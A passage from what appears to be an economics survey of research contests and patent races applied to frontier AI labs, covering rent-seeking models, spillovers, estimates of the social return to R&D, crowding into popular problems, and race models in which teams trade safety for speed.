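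This argument fails if companies have time for only a few draws, because the remaining companies cannot make up for the draws that excluded ones would have made. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that, in this case, having more than two contestants is best if exceptional ideas are valuable enough compared with ordinary ones. They suggest the US programme Operation Warp Speed, which funded COVID-19 vaccine candidates in parallel, as an example.

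### How far AI resembles a tournament

No sponsor chose the prize in the AI race. Ozdenoren and Erkurt mention AI labs as a case similar in spirit to their model, but note that a lab's earnings depend on the quality of its own results and that several labs can profit. Even when a sponsor does offer a prize, contestants may be competing for something else. Ding and Wolfstetter (2009), in *Prizes and Lemons*, describe how John Wesley Hyatt began looking for a substitute for ivory after Phelan & Collander offered $10,000 for a material that would work in billiard balls. He invented celluloid, but in 1869 he patented it instead of claiming the prize, and later licensed it for many other products too.

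A sponsor that was getting 50 draws and wanted nine could reduce the prize. Nobody sets the profits that AI labs hope to earn, so there is no reason to expect those profits to lead to the right amount of research. They could be too small or too large. In the example with one draw each, a prize of 9 leads to the best number of draws, and any limit below that number does harm. A prize of 5 attracts only five draws, so a subsidy would be better than a limit.

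The example also ignores effects on outsiders, as does Ding and Wolfstetter's model, in which only the buyer benefits from the innovation. If the best idea is worth another 100 times its quality to outsiders, thirteen draws are best. Free entry still leads to too many draws, but it yields a surplus of 146, compared with 131 under a limit of two draws, so a severe limit is worse than no limit. If the best idea instead harms outsiders by 50 times its quality, six draws are best, and free entry leaves society about 1 worse off than if nobody did any research.

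The tournament models also count only the best result, but customers use AI models from several labs. Suppose each losing idea in the original example is worth 0.5 to somebody, half of what it cost. Surplus with free entry then rises from 48 to about 73, which is more than the 65 from a limit of two draws. Thirteen draws would still be best, with a surplus of 86. If a losing idea were worth more than it cost, every additional draw would be worthwhile. A sponsor that values everybody's work should also reward it differently. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) includes a model in which, if the cost of effort is proportional to effort, the sponsor maximises total effort by giving prizes to all but one of the shortlisted contestants.

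As in the lottery contest, having several winners does not necessarily make labs race less. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model with unlimited draws, three contestants that compete for prizes of 30, 20 and nothing spend 50 in total, as much as they would if the winner took all 50. Spending depends on the reward for coming last. Two contestants that compete for prizes of 30 and 20 spend only 10 in total, because each is sure of at least 20.

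These differences undermine the case for having only two labs. Two is the best number when a sponsor can adjust the prize and needs only one good result, and even then it can be too few if each lab can make only a few attempts. The finding that useful research can be excessive still holds, because Loury reached it in a race without a sponsor.

The distinction between the number of contestants and the amount of effort also applies to AI. If a government blocks new entrants or permits mergers, but the remaining labs can buy as much computing as they want, the same spending may continue at fewer labs. A cap on each lab's effort would address spending directly. Che and Gale's point about handicaps also applies, since policies that help weaker labs catch up, such as subsidised computing, could make the leaders spend more too.

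## Contests that both waste and create, 1996–2019

A company lobbying for a monopoly and a company racing for a patent can face exactly the same decision, even though their efforts have very different effects on society. In *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, Baye and Hoppe (2003) identified conditions under which Tullock's lottery, Fullerton and McAfee's research tournament and Dasgupta and Stiglitz's patent race are the same game, meaning that they offer players the same expected payoffs for the same choices (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2012, *Strategically Equivalent Contests*). Results proved for one of these contests can therefore be applied to the others.

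### One game, three verdicts

Suppose that two companies compete, and that one that spends x, out of a combined X, can expect a net gain of

100 · x/(1 + X) − x

This is Tullock's lottery with one extra ticket that nobody owns. It could describe lobbying for a monopoly worth 100 that officials may choose not to grant.

The same formula could also describe a research tournament in which each draw of an idea costs 1, the best idea is worth 100 times its quality, and the winner keeps that value instead of receiving a fixed prize. The best of X draws is worth 100X/(X + 1) on average, and a company that made x of them has the best one with probability x/X. Multiplying the two gives 100x/(X + 1). Loury's patent race gives the same result if the patent is worth 100, the discount rate is 5 per cent and each unit of spending gives a discovery rate of 5 per cent a year.

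In each of these contests, a company spends about 25 and expects a profit of about 24. The social surplus depends on how the contest affects everyone else.

| Contest | Effect on others | Surplus if each spends 25 | Surplus if each may spend only 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying for a monopoly | Customers lose what the winner gains | −50 | −2 |
| Research | None | 48 | 65 |
| Research | Outsiders gain as much as the winner | 146 | 131 |

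The same limit saves 48 in the lobbying contest, adds 17 in the research contest without outside benefits and loses 15 in the research contest with them. The companies behave identically in all three, so nobody could choose between these policies by watching them. Likewise, the size of AI labs' budgets and the labs' readiness to raise them when a rival does are compatible with both accounts of contest spending.

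The amount contestants spend may not show how well they are doing. Chowdhury and Sheremeta use a looser definition of equivalence, under which two contests need only produce the same responses to a rival's spending. One of their examples involves a *spillover*, knowledge or value that reaches others without payment. Take the lottery with two contestants and a prize of 100, in which each spends 25 and expects to gain 25. Now suppose every unit one contestant spends also gives the other a benefit of 0.4, whoever wins. Neither can influence what it receives from its rival, so both still spend 25, but each now expects to gain 35. The contest therefore wastes 30 instead of 50.

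### When spending enlarges the prize

The case for a tax or cap in the rent-seeking model rested on the assumption that effort creates nothing. Chung (1996), in *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*, showed that contestants in Tullock's lottery spend too much even when their effort makes the prize bigger.

In his model the prize depends on what all the contestants spend together, as if a raffle added part of its ticket money to the pot. Even the loser's spending makes the prize larger. But there are diminishing returns, so each additional unit adds less than the one before. If V(X) is the prize, a lab that spends x can expect

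(x/X) · V(X) − x

With n equal labs, one more unit of spending brings the lab that spends it

(n − 1)/n · V/X + 1/n · V′(X)

Here V/X is the average return, the prize per unit of total spending, and V′(X) is the marginal return, the amount one more unit adds to the prize. A lab that spends one more unit gets an average slice of the prize for it, but 1/n of that slice is taken from what the lab's earlier spending would have won, so only the rest is a gain. The lab also gets 1/n of whatever the extra unit adds to the prize.

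For the labs as a group, an extra unit of spending is worth only its marginal return. When returns diminish, the average return is higher than the marginal return because it includes the early units, which added the most. Each lab responds partly to the average, so it keeps spending past the point where the group should stop.

Take two labs and a prize of 20√X, which doubles when total spending quadruples. The average return is 20/√X and the marginal return is 10/√X. Each lab gives them equal weight and stops when

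½ · 20/√X + ½ · 10/√X = 15/√X = 1

which means that the two spend 225 in total. Their joint optimum, where 10/√X = 1, is only 100. At 225 the prize is 300 and leaves a surplus of 75. At 100 the prize is 200 and leaves 100. The race does create something, since the last 125 of spending adds 100 to the prize, but it costs more than it creates.

Chung explains the temptation by rewriting each contestant's payoff as a share of the net surplus:

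(x/X) · (V(X) − X)

At the joint optimum, where the net surplus peaks, a small change in one lab's spending hardly affects the surplus but shifts the labs' shares. If one lab raises its spending from 50 to 60, the surplus falls from 100 to 99.8, but that lab's share rises from 50 to 54.5 per cent. Its expected gain rises from 50 to 54.4, while its rival's falls to 45.3. The loss is greater with more labs. Five would spend 324 in total and leave a surplus of 36, and nine would spend 357 and leave 21.

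Rent dissipation, the usual measure of waste, is also misleading for a prize of this kind. It measures spending as a share of the prize, which is 75 per cent in the race between two labs but 50 per cent even at the joint optimum, where nothing is wasted. Chung proposed measuring the share of the attainable surplus that the contest loses, which is 25 per cent with two labs and 64 per cent with five.

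A tax of 50 per cent on spending brings the two labs to their joint optimum, because they then stop when 15/√X equals 1.5. But it leaves them worse off: after paying 100 for resources and 50 in tax, they keep 50 from a prize of 200, compared with 75 in the untaxed race. The tax cost the contestants nothing when the prize was fixed, but here it shrinks the prize. A cap of 50 on each lab produces the same spending and leaves them 100 between them, because they pay no tax.

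Chung also showed that this result holds only if spending has enough influence on who wins. If a lab's weight in the draw grows only with the square root of its spending, the two labs together spend exactly 100 and need no correction. If it grows with the fourth root, they spend about 56, which is too little, because each leaves the other to enlarge the prize. In the extreme case where they always split the prize equally, they would spend 25 and end up with a surplus of 75, as low as in the original race. So if budgets counted for little at the AI frontier compared with good ideas, labs might spend too little even from their own point of view. Investors' willingness to pay for ever larger data centres suggests that they, at least, believe budgets count for a good deal.

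Some of Chung's examples do not quite fit his model. He says that when the US government regulated air fares and routes, airlines competed by offering lavish service, and that this was not entirely wasteful because passengers enjoyed it. But their enjoyment was not part of the airlines' prize, so his measure of surplus, the prize minus the spending, would leave it out.

### When outsiders gain too

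Suppose that the two labs' spending also creates outside benefits worth 10√X. The labs cannot collect any of this, so they still spend 225. The social surplus is now

20√X + 10√X − X

and it is largest when 15/√X = 1, which is also at 225. The untaxed race is exactly right. Capping the total at 100 would reduce the surplus from 225 to 200.

The labs would still welcome the cap because it would raise their surplus from 75 to 100, even though outsiders would lose 50. An industry's support for a joint spending limit is therefore poor evidence that the limit would serve the public.

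The two errors cancel at the margin. The last unit that a lab spends brings it a return of 1. Of this, 0.67 is an addition to the prize and 0.33 comes out of its rival's expected winnings, which is business stealing. Outsiders gain 0.33 from the same unit. More generally, if B′ is the outside benefit of one more unit of spending, the *corrective tax*, the rate that makes private spending equal the socially best amount, is

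(n − 1)/n · (V/X − V′) − B′

calculated at the best level of spending. The first part measures business stealing. If it is larger than the outside benefit, a tax or a suitable cap raises surplus. If the two are equal, the government should leave spending alone, and if the outside benefit is larger it should pay a subsidy. The table applies the rule to the two labs. An outside harm works like a negative benefit.

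| Outside effect | Best total spending | Surplus at best total | Surplus with total capped at 100 | Surplus with no policy (225) | Corrective tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 5√X | 56 | 56 | 50 | 0 | 100 per cent |
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 50 per cent |
| Benefit of 5√X | 156 | 156 | 150 | 150 | 20 per cent |
| Benefit of 10√X | 225 | 225 | 200 | 225 | None |
| Benefit of 20√X | 400 | 400 | 300 | 375 | Subsidy of 25 per cent |

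With a benefit of 5√X, the labs spend too much, but capping their combined spending at 100 gains nothing because it reduces spending too much. The best limit is about 78 per lab. The cap at 100 does harm once the outside benefit exceeds a quarter of the prize, although some restraint is still worthwhile until the benefit reaches half the prize.

The break-even point changes with the number of labs. In this example, n labs spend until √X = 10(2n − 1)/n. If the outside benefit is a fraction b of the prize, the best total is where √X = 10(1 + b). The two are equal when

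b = (n − 1)/n

So for the race to be justified, the benefit to outsiders has to be half of the prize with two labs, four-fifths with five and seven-eighths with eight. It never has to be more than the prize, however many labs compete.

That last conclusion depends on the square root. If the prize and the outside benefit both grow in proportion to Xᵃ, where a is between 0 and 1, the break-even ratio becomes

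(n − 1)/n · (1 − a)/a

With eight labs and a = 0.8, doubling total spending increases the prize by 74 per cent, and the race breaks even if outsiders gain about 0.22 times the prize. If a = 0.25, doubling spending increases the prize by only 19 per cent, and outsiders must gain 2.6 times the prize for the race to break even. The break-even gain was even higher in the nine-lab version of Loury's race, because further research added almost nothing to the discovery's present value.

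The rule counts only outside benefits that grow with spending. If outsiders gain 150 from AI models that the labs would build anyway, the best total in the example remains 100 and the 50 per cent tax is still correct. AI could thus be enormously useful to the public even if the last few hundred billion dollars of the race were mostly business stealing. Those same dollars could also be paying for research that others copy. The theory gives only the size that outside benefits would need to be, so their actual size has to be measured.

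The two versions of the example differ in whether the contestants or outsiders receive the benefits of spending. If spending only increases the prize, the contest is still wasteful as long as money has enough influence on who wins. Benefits to outsiders can be large enough that the contest is no longer wasteful overall.

### The private prize and the social value

Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2017), in *Productive and unproductive competition*, turned this separation into a general classification. They sort contests by the ratio T/V, where T is the value of a success to society and V is the winner's private prize. Competition is destructive if the ratio is negative, as with crime, and unproductive if it is zero, as when companies lobby over who gets an existing resource. Between 0 and 1 it is semi-productive, and they suggest advertising and political campaigns as examples. It is productive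 at exactly 1 and super-productive above 1. They think super-productive competition may be the most common kind, since most markets leave customers with some benefit beyond the price they pay.

It would be tidy if companies spent too much whenever the ratio was below 1 and too little whenever it was above. Guerra and colleagues found that the dividing line is higher. In their model it is possible that nobody succeeds, and in its simplest form a lab that spends e wins with probability

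e/(z + X)

where z measures how hard the problem is. With two labs, spending is excessive as long as T/V is below

1 + e/z

For example, if the prize is 90 and z is 20, each lab spends 20, and there is a one in three chance that neither succeeds. A lab's last unit of spending raises its own chance of winning by 1.1 percentage points, but half of that gain comes from lowering its rival's chance, so the chance that somebody wins rises by only half as much. The labs' spending would be right only if a success were worth twice as much to society as to the winner.

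The table shows how this dividing line moves when the conditions change. The prize is 90 throughout.

| Contest | Spending of each lab | T/V above which labs spend too little |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 20.0 | 2.00 |
| Two labs, harder problem (z = 50) | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| Three labs | 16.2 | 2.62 |
| Two labs, one-fifth of each lab's effort also helps its rival | 14.8 | 1.42 |
| Two labs, half of each lab's effort also helps its rival | 9.9 | 0.91 |

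A harder problem lowers the line because the labs' main obstacle is then the research itself, and an extra attempt is less likely to duplicate another lab's success.

Adding a third lab raises the line. As in Tullock's lottery, total spending rises, here from 40 to 49, and a larger share of each lab's gain comes from the other labs. Guerra and colleagues conclude that an industry with few competitors may come closer to the right amount of spending, as long as they do not collude, which they note runs against the usual thinking in competition policy. However, their model holds the prize and the social value fixed as the number of companies changes. If fewer companies also charged higher prices, V would rise and T would fall, and the ratio could move the other way.

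### Knowledge that leaks to rivals

The last two rows of the table involve spillovers between the labs. Suppose half of each lab's effort also strengthens its rival, perhaps because engineers change jobs and take ideas with them. Spending then gives a lab less of an advantage, so each lab cuts its budget from 20 to 9.9. But a given budget also does more good, because both labs can use each result. The best budget for society therefore falls much less, from 11.2 to 10.7 per lab if T and V are both 90. With spillovers, the labs spend slightly less than the best amount instead of almost twice as much.

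Guerra and colleagues conclude that large spillovers can make spending too low even where a success is worth no more to society than the prize. This requires a rival's spending to improve a lab's own chances on balance, as in the example where half the effort leaks. The published version of their model assumes that a rival's spending hurts a lab's chances, which would mean that labs underspend only if a success is worth more to society than the prize, but their proof covers both cases. With a leak of one-fifth, where a rival's spending still hurts, labs overspend unless a success is worth at least 1.42 times the prize.

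Once knowledge leaks between labs, an additional lab could make overspending either more or less likely. The new lab reduces the others' expected winnings, but it also learns from them and teaches them. In the example, adding a third lab raises the dividing line from 1.42 to 1.51 if a fifth of each lab's effort helps each of its rivals, and lowers it from 0.91 to 0.77 if half does.

These results differ from those of Chowdhury and Sheremeta, in whose contest spillovers left spending unchanged. There, a lab received the same benefit from its rival's work whether it won or lost, so the benefit gave it no reason to spend more or less. In the model of Guerra and colleagues, a lab's knowledge helps its rival to win, so a lab that expects this spends less. A technique that makes computing cheaper for every lab without changing their order would be closer to the first case, and one that lets a follower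 catch up with the leader would be closer to the second. A rule that made AI labs publish techniques of the second kind would therefore reduce their spending on racing as well as spread knowledge.

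## Measuring what research is worth to others, 1998–2025

Whether a government should tax or subsidise a race depends on how much additional research is worth to people outside the race. Economists have tried to measure this for research as a whole since at least 1980, and most have concluded that companies do too little research. Their estimates cover thousands of companies working on different problems, and the result can be quite different for a single crowded race. If it did carry over to AI, a limit on spending would probably be a mistake.

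### Research and productivity across industries

A common method compares industries. If productivity, meaning output relative to the labour and capital used, grows faster where companies spend more on research, the difference gives a rate of return. Jones and Williams collected six such estimates in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1997). The returns on an industry's own research ranged from 17 to 34 per cent a year and averaged 28 per cent. Three of the studies also counted research by the industry's suppliers, which brought the total to between 71 and 107 per cent.

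These studies treated research as another kind of capital, like machinery. They did not explicitly account for duplicated work, new ideas that merely replace old ones, or the help that today's knowledge gives to tomorrow's researchers. Jones and Williams worked out the return with all three included. In their thought experiment, society moves one unit of output from consumption to research this year, then cuts research next year by just enough to bring knowledge back to its old path. The social return is the extra consumption this makes possible.

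They found that the usual estimates are slightly too low, by at most the growth rate of output. The estimates omit two effects of new knowledge that nearly cancel. New knowledge makes later research cheaper, but it also lowers the value of existing ideas, because they would now cost less to rediscover. Duplication and replacement need no separate correction, because work that only repeats or replaces earlier work adds nothing to the productivity growth that the studies measured.

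The return also indicates how much research would be best. Let *a* be the exponent from the previous section, so that the flow of new ideas grows in proportion to spending raised to the power *a*. Let r be the return that society can earn on other investments and g the growth rate of output. Then

best research spending / actual spending = estimated return / (r − (1 − a)g)

Leaving out (1 − a)g is cautious because it makes the ratio smaller. With an estimated return of 28 per cent and r at 7 per cent, roughly the stock market's long-run return, the best amount of research spending is four times the actual amount. In the published version, Jones and Williams (1998) give a more cautious figure of at least two to four times. Raising r to 14 per cent would bring the ratio down to two.

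The result depends on the accuracy of the industry comparisons. Industries with good scientific opportunities are likely both to spend more on research and to grow faster, which would make research look more productive than it is. Jones and Williams assume that the studies dealt with this by controlling for such opportunities. A fourfold increase is also far outside the range of the data, so that estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how returns diminish.

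### How much duplication would change the answer

Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, instead built a model of a whole economy and chose its numbers to match US data on growth, profit margins and the useful life of inventions. Companies in the model have two reasons to do too little research, because they collect only part of the value of their inventions and earn nothing from the help they give later researchers. They also have two reasons to do too much, because they duplicate each other's work and because a new product can take over an old one's profits.

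Jones and Williams then removed these problems one at a time. If inventors could collect the full value of their inventions, research would rise by 140 per cent. If they could charge later researchers as well as users, but still collected only part of the value from users, research would rise by 16 to 36 per cent. If they ignored profits taken from older products, it would fall by 24 per cent. Companies that took duplication into account would halve their research at *a* = 0.5 and cut it by three-quarters at *a* = 0.25.

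The table shows the combined result when the interest rate is 7 per cent.

| *a* | Increase in new ideas if research doubles | Best research spending as a multiple of actual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19 per cent | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 41 per cent | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 68 per cent | 2.17 |
| 1.00 | 100 per cent | 2.55 |

Companies do slightly too much research in the first row and too little in the others. A higher interest rate makes overspending more likely, because benefits to later generations then count for less. The result depends less on how much research merely replaces existing products. At a = 0.5, companies do too little research even if only a tenth of new products add anything that did not exist before.

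So much depends on *a*. Samuel Kortum had estimated a similar parameter at about 0.2, which would mean that companies do too much research. Jones and Williams discount his figure because his model was somewhat different and because he used patent counts, which showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century despite economic growth. They put the lower limit at about 0.5, but they get it by assuming a 30 per cent return to research, a figure from the same industry comparisons that the model was supposed to check. The two methods are therefore less independent than they look. The companies in the model also spend 6.6 per cent of output on research, three times the 2.2 per cent in official statistics for industry. Jones and Williams think official statistics miss a substantial amount of research, which could explain some of the gap.

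### Neighbours in technology and rivals in the market

Industry totals cannot show how much one company gains at another's expense. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen used data on individual US companies to separate this business stealing from spillovers. They measured how close two companies were in technology by the fields in which they held patents, and how close they were in the market by the products they sold.

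A company's neighbours in technology are often not its rivals in the market. A hearing-aid maker and a phone maker may both patent sound-processing methods without competing for customers. If a company becomes more productive when its neighbours in technology do more research, it is probably learning from them, and if it loses value when its rivals do more research, they are probably taking its business.

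Companies in a promising field may all do well at once without learning from each other. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at research that companies did because of changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter the cost of research for reasons that should have little to do with how promising a field is. They found that spillovers were much larger than business stealing, and that the social return to research was at least twice the private return.

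*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data by 15 years, to 2015, and updated the measures of closeness. Spillovers were about as large as in the mid-1980s, but the ratio of marginal social to private returns had risen from 3 to 4. These estimates come closest to measuring the corrective tax from the previous section, and they support a subsidy.

These estimates, however, are averages over many companies, and they leave out harm to bystanders. Patents also only partly show who learns from whom, since companies keep some methods secret and publish others without patenting them. The tax incentives would be a poor guide if states introduced them because local technology companies were already doing well.

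Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller companies produce lower social returns, because they tend to work in technological niches where fewer others can use their results. Research by large AI companies that use similar techniques may therefore be unusually useful to others. But the companies best able to use it are often direct rivals, so business stealing may be unusually large too.

### How much innovators keep

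Another approach is to estimate how much of an invention's value the inventor keeps as profit. Suppose an invention reduces the cost of making a product by $10. If the price immediately falls by the same amount, customers get the whole benefit. If it falls by less, the inventor keeps the difference until competitors catch up. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated these profits for the US economy outside farming and for its major industries. He concluded that they are a minuscule fraction of what technological progress is worth to society. In a 2004 version of the paper, he put the share at about 2.2 per cent.

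If the prize in an AI race were also 2.2 per cent of the innovation's social value, the social value would be about 45 times the prize. Even the tenth lab in the patent-race example would then be worth having, since it needed a ratio of about 20. But the economy-wide share understates what a company can gain by winning a race. When a new product displaces an old one, part of the winner's profit comes from the company that made the old product, so total profits rise by less than the winner's. Some of the progress in the comparison also came from universities and from experience on the job, neither of which requires a company to win a race.

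Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, asked what society would lose if all research stopped for a year, which avoided having to trace who gains from whose research. Growth would pause, so income would be lower in every later year. If income per person normally grows by 1.8 per cent a year and the discount rate is 5 per cent, the loss is worth 36 per cent of a year's output. Research costs about 2.7 per cent of output, so each dollar spent on it returns about $13.

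Because the calculation compares all growth with all research spending, it already accounts for failed projects, duplication and business stealing. But it attributes all growth to research, though some may have other causes, and it assumes that research produces benefits immediately and that new ideas need no new equipment. Jones and Summers adjusted for such problems and still found it hard to get the return below $4.

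### Crowding into popular problems

Companies can do too little research overall and still do too much of one kind. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) studied how a fixed number of researchers spread across problems of different value. They assumed that whoever solves a problem receives its full value to society, so the only possible inefficiency in their model is too many researchers crowding into the same problems.

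Suppose two teams can choose between a popular problem worth 100 and another worth 60. A team working alone has an even chance of solving either problem. If two teams work independently on the same problem, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one solves it. If both choose the popular problem, each expects to gain 37.5. Switching to the other problem would bring only 30, so neither switches. But together they produce an expected 75, compared with 80 if they split up. The second team adds only 25 to the expected value of work on the popular problem, and the other 12.5 it expects to gain is taken from the first team's expected gain.

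Hopenhayn and Squintani found the same bias when many researchers choose among many problems and each problem is a patent race like Loury's. Suppose two problems are worth 100 times and ten times as much as the least valuable problem anybody works on. In the market, the first attracts 11 times as many researchers as the second, but in the best allocation it would attract only about four times as many. Problems can also be popular because they are easy or cheap to solve, so the bias can favour those problems as well as important discoveries.

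These figures assume that researchers stay with one problem. The losses can be much larger if they move on to another when somebody succeeds, because each time one team wins, the others incur the cost of switching. Competitors also hurry to solve valuable problems that society could leave for later. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's example, one problem is worth three times as much as the other. A single team has a three-in-eight chance of solving either problem, and two teams working on the same problem together have a one-in-two chance. If there is time for only one attempt, splitting up is as good as both choosing the valuable problem. With time for a second attempt, splitting up is about 2 per cent better, because the valuable problem is more likely to remain unsolved for the second round. Both teams still start with the valuable problem, since a team that left it for later would have to share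 the benefit with its rival.

Hopenhayn and Squintani estimate, in a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the best allocation is worth up to about 20 per cent more than the market's when researchers cannot move. The gap is largest when a few problems are worth far more than the rest, but it becomes negligible when the inequality is extreme. They think the losses may be orders of magnitude larger when researchers can move.

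The bias arises because each extra researcher adds less to a problem that many are already working on. In the nine-lab race, doubling the labs to 18 would raise the present value of the discovery by less than 3 per cent. In Jones and Williams's model, doubling all research produces 41 per cent more ideas at a = 0.5, partly because the extra researchers can work on different things. An economy can therefore do far too little research overall and still contain a race whose last few entrants contribute almost nothing.

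But a popular field is not always overcrowded. If doubling the number of researchers raises the chance of success by the same percentage in crowded and uncrowded fields, the market allocation of researchers is the best one. Hopenhayn and Squintani also mention a 2020 model by Lee in which a valuable problem attracts too few researchers because it is hard. Their own model assumes that innovators receive the same share of an innovation's social value in every field. If AI research gave outsiders an unusually large share of its value, more researchers should work on it than the model implies.

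Stronger patents would not fix crowding, because a patent rewards researchers only after they have solved a problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising less profitable fields instead, funded partly by a levy on patent profits. Unlike a cap on total research, this would change what researchers work on without reducing how much research they do.

### What the race to the Moon did for industry

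Countries also race each other. The US government spent heavily on space research in the 1960s to beat the Soviet Union, and Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley (2025) measured the effect on manufacturing in *Moonshot*. Simply comparing places with and without NASA contracts could mislead, because NASA may have chosen companies that were going to grow anyway. Kantor and Whalley instead used the fact that rivalry with the Soviet Union influenced which technologies the government wanted. Places that already specialised in those technologies received a windfall for reasons unrelated to their own prospects.

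Kantor and Whalley found that research by NASA contractors increased output, employment and investment in space-related manufacturing. Some of the local growth came from workers who moved there, but they did not find that the national gain was smaller than the local one. The gains were about as large as those from other kinds of government spending, so the results give little reason to think that research money did more for manufacturing than ordinary public spending would have.

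The space programme's manufacturing figures are evidence against assuming that every technological race produces exceptional spillovers, but they leave out most of the value of satellites and scientific knowledge. The programme also differed from the AI race because a government chose the goal and paid for the work, while the leading AI companies mostly choose their own projects and expect customers to pay.

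### The last dollar, and where it comes from

Jones and Summers calculated an average return of $13, but a decision about a tax or a cap depends on the marginal return, which is what the last dollar adds. The two can differ greatly. In the earlier race between two labs with outside benefits of 10√X, the average return to society was 2, but the last unit returned exactly 1.

The marginal return, which is the return on the last dollar spent, equals the average return times the exponent *a*. If *a* is 0.25 and the average return is $13 per dollar, the last dollar returns a little over $3. If the average is $4, the last dollar returns $1 and just breaks even. In the nine-lab race, *a* is about 0.05, so even if the research returned $13 per dollar on average, the last dollar would return only about 70 cents.

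The industry and company studies come closer to estimating marginal returns, because they measure what happens when companies do somewhat more research. But they measure this for a typical company, whose extra research may be the first serious attempt at a problem, whereas the last dollar spent in a race pays for one more attempt at a problem that several well-funded rivals are already working on.

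The value of research spending to society also depends on whether it adds researchers or moves them from other fields. Suppose an AI lab pays a researcher 1 for work worth 2 to society. If the researcher's previous work was worth 3, society loses 1 from the move, even though the new work is worth more than the salary. The salary does not reveal this loss, because the previous employer did not collect the full value of the work either. If labs bid against each other for the same people, part of the spending is only a transfer to those people, since doubling everyone's pay doubles the budget without producing more research.

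If a tax on AI research leads researchers to go back to medicine or materials science, the total amount of research may hardly fall. In that case, an estimate that society needs more research is no argument against the tax. The case for the tax depends instead on whether the benefits to others, after subtracting business stealing, are larger in AI or in the fields the researchers return to.

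## AI races with a risk of catastrophe, 2016–2026

In the contests described so far, a loser lost only what it had spent. If the winner of an AI race releases a system that causes a disaster, its rivals suffer along with everybody else. In the welfare account this is an outside harm, but an unusual one because it also falls on the contestants, so the prospect of it might seem likely to restrain them.

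*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a shared risk of catastrophe need not deter labs from racing. Suppose that two labs could each release a powerful system now. Whichever lab goes first, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which each lab would lose 1,000. A lab therefore expects to lose 100 whether it or its rival goes first, but it collects the prize only if it goes first. Because the expected loss is the same either way, even a disaster ten times as bad would not deter either lab.

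This works only if the rival would release an equally dangerous system at about the same time anyway. The danger still matters if a lab's restraint would make the winning system safer or persuade the rival to wait.

### Winning by neglecting safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published one of the first models of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Naudé and Dimitri (2018) summarise it in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model, several teams compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could tackle any kind of problem about as well as a person can. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AGI does no harm.

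*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates two other parts of the model. The first is capability, which ranges from 0 to a maximum, μ. When μ is high, differences in capability tend to decide the race, and a team gives up relatively little by being careful. The second is enmity between teams, which affects whether a team prefers a rival's safe victory to a disaster.

Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If enmity is complete, the runner-up gains nothing from a rival's victory and will cut its safety to zero if necessary. The highest safety level at which the leader can still win is then 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the runner-up values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4. The runner-up could overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, and it prefers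 a 40 per cent chance of the leader's safe victory, even at half the value, to a less than 20 per cent chance of its own.

The table gives the chance of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. In the basic case, μ is 1, enmity is complete and capabilities are public. Each other column changes one of these conditions.

| Teams | Basic case | Capability counts for more (μ = 4) | Half enmity | Nobody knows any capability, even their own |
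|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 per cent | 23 per cent | 42 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 5 | 83 per cent | 45 per cent | 67 per cent | 80 per cent |

More teams make a disaster more likely because the leader's margin over the next team shrinks. Knowing how advanced rivals are also adds to the danger, which was one of the 2016 paper's more surprising findings. A leader that can see a rival close behind knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead, whereas a team that cannot see its rivals does not know whether cutting safety further would change who wins. This is an argument against making labs reveal how advanced their systems are, although other kinds of disclosure may help.

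This model does not include decisions about how much to spend, so it cannot show what a cap or a tax on spending would do. Its results do support having fewer teams.

### A second prize and a tax on dangerous AGI

Naudé and Dimitri wanted to know how a government could influence the number of teams. In their all-pay contest, a team that spends x, out of a combined X, wins with probability

a · x/(b + X)

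where a is the best chance that any amount of money could buy it and b measures how hard the research is. Unusually, the teams do not maximise profit. They maximise their chance of winning and stop only where they would start to expect a loss.

If the prize is 100, a = 0.4 and b = 20, a single team breaks even when 40/(20 + X) = 1, so it spends 20 and has a 20 per cent chance of success. A rival with a = 0.35 could break even only if combined spending were 15 or less, so it stays out. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the most competitive teams will race. They estimated in 2018 that perhaps half a dozen could seriously compete, and found this reassuring.

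The result depends on what the teams want. If the stronger team maximises profit instead, it spends less and leaves room for the weaker team to compete. In the example, the stronger team then spends 4.4, while the weaker team, which still wants to win at any price it can cover, spends 10.6. The chance that somebody builds AGI falls from 20 to 16 per cent, but the weaker team is now more likely to build it than the stronger one.

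Naudé and Dimitri then add an intermediate prize for an advanced system that falls short of AGI. Suppose this prize is worth 40 and *a* in the formula for winning it is 0.5. The team now spends 40 instead of 20. Its chance of building AGI rises from 20 to 27 per cent, and it also has a one in three chance of ending up with the lesser system. (Their formula would put the chance of AGI at 40 per cent, because it treats winnings from the second prize as extra chances of winning the first.) The second prize increases spending because a team has to spend money to win it, whereas the reward for the loser in Doraszelski's patent race made companies try less hard.

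Naudé and Dimitri recommend a second prize because they expect more investment to produce a better and friendlier AGI. Their model does not support this expectation, because in it investment only raises the chance of success, and no team chooses how safe to be. They do say that a second prize would make public control more urgent.

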